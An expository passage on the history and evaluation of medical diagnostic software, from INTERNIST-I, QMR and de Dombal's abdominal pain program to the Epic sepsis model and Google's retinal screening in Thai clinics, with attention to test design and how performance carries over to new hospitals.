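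Each profile lists the findings that can occur in a disease, with two numbers for each. The *evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests this disease rather than another. The *frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Evoking strength roughly corresponds to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity, two quantities used in testing alarms. Every finding also has an *import*, from 1 to 5, which is how much it needs explaining in any patient and is the same for all diseases. The team judged the numbers from the literature and experts' advice, because measured values mostly didn't exist.

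The program turns the numbers into points:

| Number | Finding present and in the disease's profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent in the patient (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a disease accounts for three of a patient's findings, with evoking strengths of 3, 2 and 2. The disease earns 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 points for these. It loses 15 points because the patient lacks a finding that has a frequency of 4 in this disease, and another 10 because the patient has a finding of import 3 that the disease doesn't explain. Its score is 15.

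Sick people often have several diseases at once, so ranking diseases by score is not enough. The program also has to work out which diseases are rival explanations of the same problem and which could both be present. It treats two diseases as competitors if one of them explains nothing that the other leaves unexplained.

For example, suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and a swollen knee. One liver disease explains the jaundice and the urine, and another explains only the jaundice. These two are competitors because the second explains nothing that the first doesn't. A joint disease that explains only the knee is not a competitor, because neither liver disease explains the knee, and the patient may have it as well as a liver disease.

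The program settles on the leading disease if it has no competitors or is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Because only the size of the lead matters, the disease in the example, with a score of just 15, would win if its nearest competitor had −75.

If no disease has a large enough lead, the program asks more questions, chosen according to the scores. When the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings that would confirm the leader. When five or more diseases, including the leader, are within 45 points of the top score, it asks about findings common in those diseases, since a few negative answers can eliminate several at once. When two to four are that close, it asks questions meant to separate their scores. It asks about history and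 physical signs before expensive or invasive tests.

Once the program had settled on a disease, it set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest, giving bonus points to diseases linked to the one it had just diagnosed. This let it build up a diagnosis with several parts. In a sample case, a woman with liver disease, it first diagnosed chronic active hepatitis. It then added fluid in the abdomen and a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, both of which can follow from hepatitis. However, it could not go back on a conclusion if later evidence contradicted it.

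### The 1982 test and the cases left out

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on the case records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a well-known series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, an invited expert, called the discussant, reasons through a puzzling patient's record, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The team had refined INTERNIST-I on other cases from the series, so they tested it on cases from 1969, a year they had not used. They entered only the findings given to the discussant. Researchers have since used cases from the same journal to test language models.

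The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses. Miller and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the program or doctor either stated it outright or listed it first among the possibilities left unresolved.

| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright, correct | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| First on an unresolved list, correct | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, out of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
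| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I scored close to the clinicians who had treated the patients and well below the discussants. It named slightly fewer diseases that the patients didn't have. This was impressive for a program that added up points from hand-written lists. But with only 43 diagnoses, chance alone could easily move a score of 58% by 15 percentage points in either direction. Project members had also read the final diagnoses in order to choose the cases, so any of them who then translated a case into the program's vocabulary would have known the answer.

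The choice of cases matters more for a claim about all of internal medicine. Miller and colleagues looked at 42 cases and dropped 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program. They explained that the program could not possibly name a disease it had no profile for, so such a case would not be a fair test. They estimated that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being covered, the chance that all three are covered is

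0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42%.

Keeping 19 cases out of 42, or 45%, was therefore about what they expected.

This is a reasonable way to test the reasoning method, but it measures performance only on the part of medicine that the program covered, and a doctor with a new patient doesn't know in advance whether the disease is on the list. INTERNIST-I got 25 of 43 diagnoses right, or 58%, where it had a profile. If it covered 70 to 75% of the field and got no diagnoses right elsewhere, its accuracy over the whole field would be about 41 to 44%. This is a rough illustration rather than a result, because nobody ran the program on the 23 missing cases. The doctors' scores need no such correction, since no fixed list limited what they could diagnose. On this estimate, the gap between the program and the hospital clinicians grows from 7 percentage points to more than 20.

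The true figure could be lower still. Miller and colleagues report that the excluded diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others, but the procedure also favours patients with fewer diseases. At 75% coverage, a case with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of staying in the test, and a case with four has a 32% chance. Cases with many diseases were the hardest for INTERNIST-I, because it worked on one problem at a time and could not assess the case as a whole.

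Miller and colleagues openly reported such weaknesses. The program's most common error, made six times in the test, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed low potassium in the blood to a brain disturbance from liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It could not consider the order of events or where organs lie, and it once diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with an inflamed pancreas. Like MYCIN's formula, its scoring counted related findings twice, such as raised bile pigment in the blood and the same pigment in the urine.

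The 1982 paper on INTERNIST-I, a program with very broad aims, concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that a refined version would need a trial comparing it with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to patients. The paper also warned against using published puzzle cases to approve a program for clinical use.

### The commercial successors

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several programs that offered diagnostic help across internal medicine, including QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case.

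The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not considered but found relevant when they saw them. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs for physicians able to pick out the useful information and ignore the rest. In an editorial in the same issue, Jerome Kassirer, the journal's editor, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C.

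Later studies did not produce a more precise figure. A systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled the published tests and put the rate of correct diagnoses at 81% for Meditel, 68% for DXplain, 64% for QMR and 62% for Iliad. But each program's results differed from study to study, so these averages are a poor guide to how a program would perform in a particular hospital. For Iliad, the review attributed 99% of the variation to real differences among the studies rather than to chance.

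A Canadian team tested QMR in conditions closer to ordinary practice. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients on a teaching ward in Calgary and found 154 whom doctors had referred with an undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was certain. Two physicians who were familiar with QMR but not expert in it entered what had been known at the time of referral, without knowing the final diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was among QMR's top five suggestions in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other. It was somewhere on the list in 65% of cases, but some lists were very long. For one woman with an abscess near the ovary, QMR listed more than 200 possibilities and ranked the correct one 156th.

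Unlike the Pittsburgh team, the Canadians kept the cases that QMR could not have solved, which were the 17 of 154 where it had no profile for the disease. Leaving these out raises the two scores only to 45% and 41%. Most of the failures therefore involved diseases that QMR did cover, and adding more diseases would not have been enough to fix the program.

The 40% figure from the Canadian test is hard to judge because the test had no group of doctors working from the same information. Doctors can also do badly on difficult written cases. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* compared two later programs with two physicians who had no specialist expertise. The physicians identified the main diagnosis in only 14 of 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and both programs did better.

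What the user enters also makes a great difference. In an earlier study, QMR's top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 93% of 27 published hospital cases, after researchers entered all the final information, including test results. The Canadian team used different cases, but thought that the timing of the information explained their lower scores. They pointed out that doctors need suggestions early and are unlikely to turn to a computer once the diagnosis is clear.

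## Why the early programs were rarely used with patients

MYCIN and INTERNIST-I both did respectably on written cases, but neither became part of ordinary care. In 1987 William Schwartz, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that few if any such programs had "active roles as consultants to physicians". (This is the Schwartz who had expected in 1970 that computers would transform the doctor's job.)

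### What became of the programs

MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in late 1978. They write in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they kept it on a Stanford research computer for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date because new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

INTERNIST-I remained a research program. A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and only people with an account on the Stanford computer that hosted the program could run it (Miller 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*). Users had to enter findings in the program's exact words, such as "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT" (Myers, *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*). Over two decades the team ran about 2,000 cases through INTERNIST-I and its successor QMR, mostly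 to find gaps in the disease profiles. Jack Myers thought both programs were useful for teaching because students could look up why a question mattered.

QMR ran on a personal computer and reached more doctors. The team gave free copies to physicians who took a tutorial of three half-days at the American College of Physicians' annual meeting. In 1990 a team member left the university to sell the program through a company that a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation soon bought. Sales later faltered, and by 2010 nobody was selling QMR. Miller guesses that buyers had too little training. At the tutorials, capable doctors could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. They expected functions it lacked and were unaware of some it had.

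The makers of Iliad and DXplain also hoped to reach ordinary practice. Warner's *The Iliad Program* presented Iliad as a personal consultant for family doctors, and DXplain's makers offered it over a nationwide computer network. Neither fact shows how many doctors consulted the programs about patients. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) accepted that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but thought this summary misleading because simpler diagnostic programs had become common.

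### Time, records and need

MYCIN's builders gave several reasons for never taking it to the wards. They doubted that doctors wanted it, because most seemed satisfied with their own choices of antibiotics, despite good evidence that those choices were often bad. Doctors would also have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The project was losing two infection specialists and had trouble raising money to extend a program that already worked, and the builders preferred to start on a better design.

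This is candid testimony, but it is partly a prediction. Nobody put MYCIN on a ward, so nobody observed doctors rejecting it.

The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow experimental chemotherapy plans. Its designers began by studying how information moved through the clinic. Doctors entered the patient's data on a screen that looked like the paper form they used to fill in. While they typed, the program worked out a treatment, which they could accept or change. The process took five to seven minutes, and doctors needed 30 minutes of training. The clinic began limited use in May 1981. The clinic's experience suggests that doctors will use a program that replaces a chore they already have, although ONCOCIN's task was narrower than MYCIN's and the account comes from its builders.

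In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker called the lack of electronic data "perhaps the greatest limitation", along with the difficulty of fitting advice into a doctor's routine. Few hospitals and practices had usable electronic records. A doctor who wanted to try two programs had to enter the same patient's data twice, using a different vocabulary for each program.

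Electronic records later made it possible to collect much of this information automatically, but doctors still did not take up the old programs. An article quoted on Interweave Consulting's blog (2017) therefore concludes that data entry cannot be the whole explanation. That seems right, but two facts weaken the argument. MYCIN's knowledge was decades old by the time hospitals had such records, and the records did not immediately end the typing. In an interview on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, a supporter of diagnostic programs still expected automatic extraction of symptoms only in the near future.

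Two other common explanations fit MYCIN poorly. One is that doctors won't trust a program that cannot explain itself, but MYCIN could already show the rules behind its advice. Physicians surveyed by the Stanford group in 1980 did rate explanation as the most important feature of an advice program, but what people say they want may differ from what they use. Maojo and Kulikowski (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine*, cite a recent study in which many physicians who had used generative AI did not much mind whether its explanations were correct, as long as its decisions were good.

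The other explanation is legal liability. Fear of lawsuits may have made some hospitals or vendors cautious, but it is unlikely to have been the deciding factor in whether MYCIN was used with patients. MYCIN's builders do not list it among their reasons, and doctors did use ONCOCIN's advice on chemotherapy, which would have raised the same worry.

### Why a wider field was harder

Schwartz and colleagues gave a technical reason why no reliable program covered a field as broad as internal medicine. The effect of each if-then rule depends on the other rules, even though each looks independent. Suppose a program for infections has a rule that fever and a high white cell count suggest a bacterial infection. If its builders extend it to cover leukaemia and inflammatory diseases, the same rule will apply to many patients who have no infection. The builders can write exceptions, but each may change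 the results of other rules that rely on the first.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A program with *n* rules has

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs of rules. That is 124,750 pairs for 500 rules, roughly MYCIN's size, and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but the builders have to find the ones that do.

Schwartz and colleagues traced the problem to rules that record what experts do but not why. MYCIN's builders came to a similar view in *Major Lessons from This Work*. MYCIN stored a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness) and a correlation (meningitis outbreaks are associated with crowded housing) in the same form. The program had no way to distinguish a definition, which holds everywhere, from a correlation, which may fail in another town.

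INTERNIST-I had a different problem because it used disease profiles instead of rules. Each profile described one disease in isolation, but diseases can change each other's signs. Szolovits and Pauker give the example of a patient with one disease that raises the level of a salt in the blood and another that lowers it. The measured level may be normal, yet it would be odd to list "normal" as a sign of either disease. Treatment causes the same problem, since doctors often give it to bring abnormal values back to normal. Writing a separate profile for every combination is impractical, because 500 diseases form 124,750 pairs, not counting larger combinations.

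Researchers therefore tried to model how diseases produce their signs. The program ABEL did this for disorders of the blood's acid and salt balance, at five levels of detail. It was meant to reason simply about simple cases, but almost any unexpected finding made it use the most detailed and slowest level. In Pittsburgh, Harry Pople designed a successor to INTERNIST-I that could handle the timing and severity of illness. Myers gave up on supplying its knowledge, saying that he had already put ten years' work into the disease profiles and did not have another "person-century" left.

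This account explains well why broad programs stayed unreliable, but not why nobody used MYCIN, which performed well in the narrow field where its builders tested it. Better explanations for MYCIN are that it made extra work and that doctors felt no need for it.

Field researchers also found that medical knowledge as builders wrote it down differed from medicine as people practised it. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who observed AI laboratories from the late 1980s, described in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) how builders treated knowledge as something in an expert's head that interviews could extract. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they missed the things people do without noticing and the tasks they divide among colleagues. Marc Berg, in *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997), studied decision tools in hospitals and found that staff had to reorganise their work around a tool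 before it could function, for example by recording data in the form it required. Both researchers closely observed a few projects, which is good for finding such problems but not for measuring how often they cause a program to fail.

### Where computer advice succeeded

Schwartz and colleagues could name only small practical successes in medicine. Rule-based programs interpreted lung function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory method that separates proteins. In both tasks an instrument supplies the measurements and relatively few conclusions are possible, so the builders avoided the worst problems of entering data and covering a broad range of conditions. PERFEX, a later expert system for reading heart scans, also reached the market. Maojo and Kulikowski report that it took two years to build and about five more to evaluate at several centres before it was approved for clinical use.

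Reminders and treatment advice also did well. Some hospitals built them into the computer system staff already used, such as HELP, which Szolovits and Pauker mention. The program could then check an order against the patient's record without waiting for a doctor to ask.

*Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance and Patient Outcomes* (Hunt, Haynes and colleagues, 1998) reviewed 68 controlled trials of computer advice, not all of them randomised. Of the 45 trials on preventive care and other medical care, 33 found that the advice improved practice. Only one of the five trials on diagnosis found an improvement, though five trials are too few for a firm conclusion. These counts also don't show how many patients recovered, because they measure changes in doctors' practice. Still, the trials are much stronger evidence than the builders' recollections,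 and they show that doctors did not reject computer advice in general.

### What the programs did for doctors

A program that can reach the right answer may still not help the person who consults it. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested this with 216 people at three US medical centres, split equally among experienced physicians, senior trainees and final-year medical students. Each participant listed diagnoses for nine difficult cases based on real patients, first without a program and then after using either QMR or Iliad.

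People had the correct diagnosis on their lists in 39.5% of cases before they used a program and in 45.4% afterwards. They added it in 232 cases but dropped it in 117. The programs therefore helped in about a fifth of the cases people had initially got wrong, and misled them in about 15% of those they had got right. Students gained most, and QMR helped more than Iliad.

Friedman and colleagues had no control group that reconsidered each case without a program. Some of the six-point gain may have come from the second look, so that figure probably overstates what the programs contributed.

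Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, asked 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, to diagnose written cases using QMR. The cases were chosen to vary in difficulty and in the likely quality of QMR's information. The physicians did better on the easier cases and where the program gave better information. They could also tell a helpful suggestion from irrelevant ones. But every physician had QMR, and doctors do better on easy cases anyway, so the study cannot show how much the program improved their answers.

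How much a program helps also depends on who enters the data. When a developer of Isabel, a later program that accepted ordinary text, typed in the key findings from 199 cases, the program's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 95% of them. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system on the reduction of diagnostic errors* warns that clinicians might still not benefit, partly because different users enter different findings.

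A program that waits for a doctor to ask for help may also come too late. Myers had started INTERNIST-I partly because busy doctors often failed to think of the right disease even when they had the facts, and such a doctor may not realise that help is needed. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes a trial in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed simulated patients. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking their own questions were right about six percentage points more often than those without help. Showing alternatives after the doctor had chosen a diagnosis produced no clear gain, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit of similar size.

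### The "Greek Oracle"

Two of QMR's developers, Miller and Masarie, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that so few doctors accepted the early programs partly because their builders had adopted too ambitious a model of consultation. In the oracle model, a doctor brings the case to the computer, answers its questions and receives a diagnosis. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed that this wasted the doctor's skill in observing patients and left the doctor too little control. Miller later pointed out that most clinicians keep some of their diagnostic ability even when a case is hard.

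QMR let doctors choose how much help to take. At its simplest, it was a reference book that listed, for example, the diseases most easily confused with gout. A doctor could also enter a few puzzling findings and see what might connect them. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining first. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis and ask which findings that diagnosis failed to explain. The full consultation was still available, but most of the other functions took seconds or a few minutes.

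QMR's sales later fell, so abandoning the oracle model was not enough to keep a program in use. Miller and Masarie may still have been right about that model, because QMR had other problems, including the training it required and its long lists of suggestions.

Early programs were designed as oracles partly because of what computers could not do. MYCIN's builders had the program ask the questions largely because it could not understand a doctor's own description of a patient. Doctors therefore had to wait for MYCIN to ask about a fact they already knew was crucial. A language model can read the notes, accept a new fact at any point and criticise a diagnosis on request, so doctors can use the same system as a reference book or as an oracle.

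Maojo and Kulikowski think that the oracle is returning with generative AI, and that its makers still have to evaluate it systematically. They also say that distrust of the early programs has in many cases given way to trust. If so, a doctor who defers too readily may now be a bigger worry than one who never consults the program. A much more capable model may deserve more deference than INTERNIST-I did, but it still depends on someone noticing and recording what is happening to the patient. The physicians in the Brussels pilot mostly used their assistant more like QMR's reference functions than like an oracle.

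## When a system moves to new hospitals and patients

A diagnostic program can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new hospital and still be much less useful there, because its positive predictive value falls when the disease is rarer. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 67% of its alarms are correct if 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 14% are correct if 2% of patients have it.

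Sensitivity and specificity often change after a move as well. Staff record findings differently. One ward may take blood pressure every hour and another every eight hours, which gives a program that looks for a falling trend far fewer readings to use. Equipment differs too, and in Toronto a change of image format made a kidney model useless. Treatment habits matter because programs learn from them. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried, the order itself is a warning sign there, but not at a hospital that tests everyone. Staffing also matters, because an accurate alarm doesn't help if nobody on the night shift is free to answer it.

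### De Dombal's abdominal pain program

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds ran into several of these problems early, with a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. Doctors often see patients with such pain and have to decide quickly whether to operate. Only a few diagnoses are likely, and seven categories covered 97% of the patients in the Leeds team's first large test.

MYCIN and INTERNIST-I relied on numbers that experts had judged. The Leeds program used counts from past patients and combined them with Bayes' theorem, the commonest method in the 58 studies that Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979) reviewed in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*. For a disease *D* and a patient's findings *S*,

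P(*D* given *S*) = P(*S* given *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*S*).

The probability that the patient has the disease therefore depends on how often people with the disease have these findings and how common the disease is among the hospital's patients. Dividing by P(*S*), the share of all patients who have the findings, makes the probabilities of the possible diagnoses add up to 1. The program calculated this probability for each disease and reported the most likely one.

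The frequency of each disease varies from place to place. In Leeds in 1971, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain for which doctors found no serious cause. Suppose a finding is four times as common in appendicitis as in unexplained pain. If these are the only two possibilities, a Leeds patient with the finding has a 70% chance of appendicitis. At a hospital where 10% of patients have appendicitis and 67% have unexplained pain, the chance is 37%. Hospitals do differ this much in unexplained pain. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports that it accounted for about half of these patients at Leeds General Infirmary and two thirds at Whipps Cross in London.

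During 1971 the Leeds team ran the program on 304 patients as they came in, without showing the results to the doctors treating them. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient and 77.0% for the registrars, the middle-ranking doctors whose findings the team entered. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with unexplained pain, while the senior doctors did so in 27. The team counted eight cases as failures because the program did not cover the patients' diseases. The Pittsburgh team left out cases of this kind when it tested INTERNIST-I.

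The doctors improved as well. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks later reported that the share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then moved back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972. They suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of describing each patient to a computer.

Adams and colleagues, including de Dombal, then took the program to eight English hospitals, where more than 250 doctors saw 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and in 65.3% afterwards. Burst appendixes fell from 23.7% to 11.5% of appendicitis cases, and needless operations fell by almost half. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

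Four of the hospitals divided their doctors into groups to test which part of the package was working. Structured forms alone, which made doctors ask every patient the same questions, raised the accuracy of first diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Forms and computer together raised it to 64.8%, and when doctors also received feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged at least 68%. More than half of the gain from forms and computer came with the forms, although the team's statistical analysis showed that the two contributed about equally. Some of the improvement came from a drop in missing diagnoses, which counted as errors. The first doctor gave no diagnosis in 14% of cases before the trial and in 2% during it.

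The program was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it, far below the 91.8% of 1971. It now compared each patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries, and any one hospital's patients may not resemble that mixture. But less experienced doctors were also supplying the findings, and they tended not to run the cases they thought obvious. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. The source of a program's figures can also affect its accuracy. In an earlier comparison that Rogers and colleagues cite, a program was right in 91.1% of cases when it used figures from medical records and 82.2% when it used doctors' estimates.

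Although the program's accuracy transferred poorly to new hospitals, its benefits transferred fairly well, probably because so much of the benefit came from the forms and the attention. The results are therefore encouraging for hospitals, but they make it hard to credit the software. The study also compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes may have contributed. To guard against this, Adams and colleagues started the parts of the package at different times in four hospitals.

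### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to a large share of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that automatically calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that it could distinguish a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.76).

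Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and published the results in 2021. Its AUC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Most of these correct alarms were for patients already getting the right care, and only 183 were for patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

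Epic replied that its system had helped to save thousands of lives. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. It also said that the Michigan team had set the alarm threshold low, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this cannot explain the 0.63. (In 2023 Epic objected to a different study because its threshold was several points higher than most customers used, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.)

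The two sides had also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

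A model trained on Epic's definition can learn to recognise a doctor's suspicion of sepsis instead of the disease. Michigan researchers looked for this in a second analysis, using the records of 77,000 patients, which the university described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

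Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists earlier tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of several hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, and so where warnings were most needed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* put the model's average AUC at 0.65, below the range Epic had reported.

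Epic responded in a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that most of those studies had tested its older models. Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method and a better definition of sepsis, and each health system can train it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alarm in each one at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

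| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site on the same patients, so the improvement is real. Version 2 also performed fairly well, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a hospital that copied another's alarm setting could get far too many alarms or far too few, because a score of 37 at Emory was equivalent to a score of 14 at Michigan.

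MetroHealth had the least sepsis, yet its alarms were more often correct than Michigan's because the difference in specificity outweighed the difference in prevalence. The mix of patients may explain part of this. Half of MetroHealth's visits lasted about five hours or less, which suggests many people had minor complaints, and a model can easily rank a sprained ankle below a serious infection. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, saw a similar effect when they ran version 2 silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC was 0.89 over all visits, two thirds of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and 0.75 among patients admitted through that department.

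Measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Under the definition used to train the model, a threshold that caught 82% of cases had a positive predictive value of 11%.

Epic claimed that its first model could serve hundreds of hospitals with one set of weights. For version 2, it makes the more modest and more believable claim that a hospital can fit the model to its own patients and should then check the result. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using version 2 as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

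### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's program for reading eye photographs had much better early results on stored images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. In 2016 a Google team led by Varun Gulshan reported training it on about 128,000 photographs and testing it on two separate collections. The AUC was 0.99 on both. At one setting, the program's sensitivity was 90% on one collection and 87% on the other, with a specificity of about 98%.

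Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use the program in 11 clinics in Thailand and published their findings in 2020. Nurses had sometimes waited weeks for a specialist to assess the photographs they sent, while the program could assess them in minutes. But it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to read. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Staff also had to upload each image, and when one clinic's connection failed for two hours, nurses screened about half as many people as they had planned.

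Under the study's rules, a patient with an unreadable photograph had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. Sensitivity on readable photographs doesn't measure these effects. If a program rejects 21% of photographs and catches 90% of cases in the rest, and disease is equally common in both groups, it finds only about 71% of all cases. The 21% of cases in the rejected photographs can be found only if those patients make the trip to a specialist.

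The program later did well in Thailand's national screening scheme. In a study published in 2022, covering more than 7,600 patients at nine sites, it caught 91% of the cases that threatened sight, with a specificity of 95%. Specialists reading the photographs caught 85% at about the same specificity. This is solid evidence that the program can stay accurate in ordinary clinics, though the study did not measure how many people kept their sight. Accuracy also varies between programs, so one program's good results can't be assumed to hold for others. When American researchers tried seven programs from several companies on photographs from nearly 24,000 veterans in 2021, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%.

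### Warning systems and hospital deaths

Some hospital warning systems have been associated with fewer deaths at several sites. TREWS, a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Its developers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

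Every patient in that comparison had an alarm, so it is more direct evidence for the value of a quick response than for the software. Doctors may respond fastest to patients with textbook symptoms, who are also easier to treat, and adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. A randomised trial of a sepsis alarm in a Thai hospital, which the same review describes, avoided this problem. The share of patients receiving antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. This measures the process of care rather than survival, though the two are plausibly linked.

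The largest recent claim of lives saved concerns the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will suddenly get worse. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals belonging to RWJBarnabas Health, and published the study in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the health system's announcement (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026), the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% before the index was introduced to 18.6% afterwards, and the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for risk.

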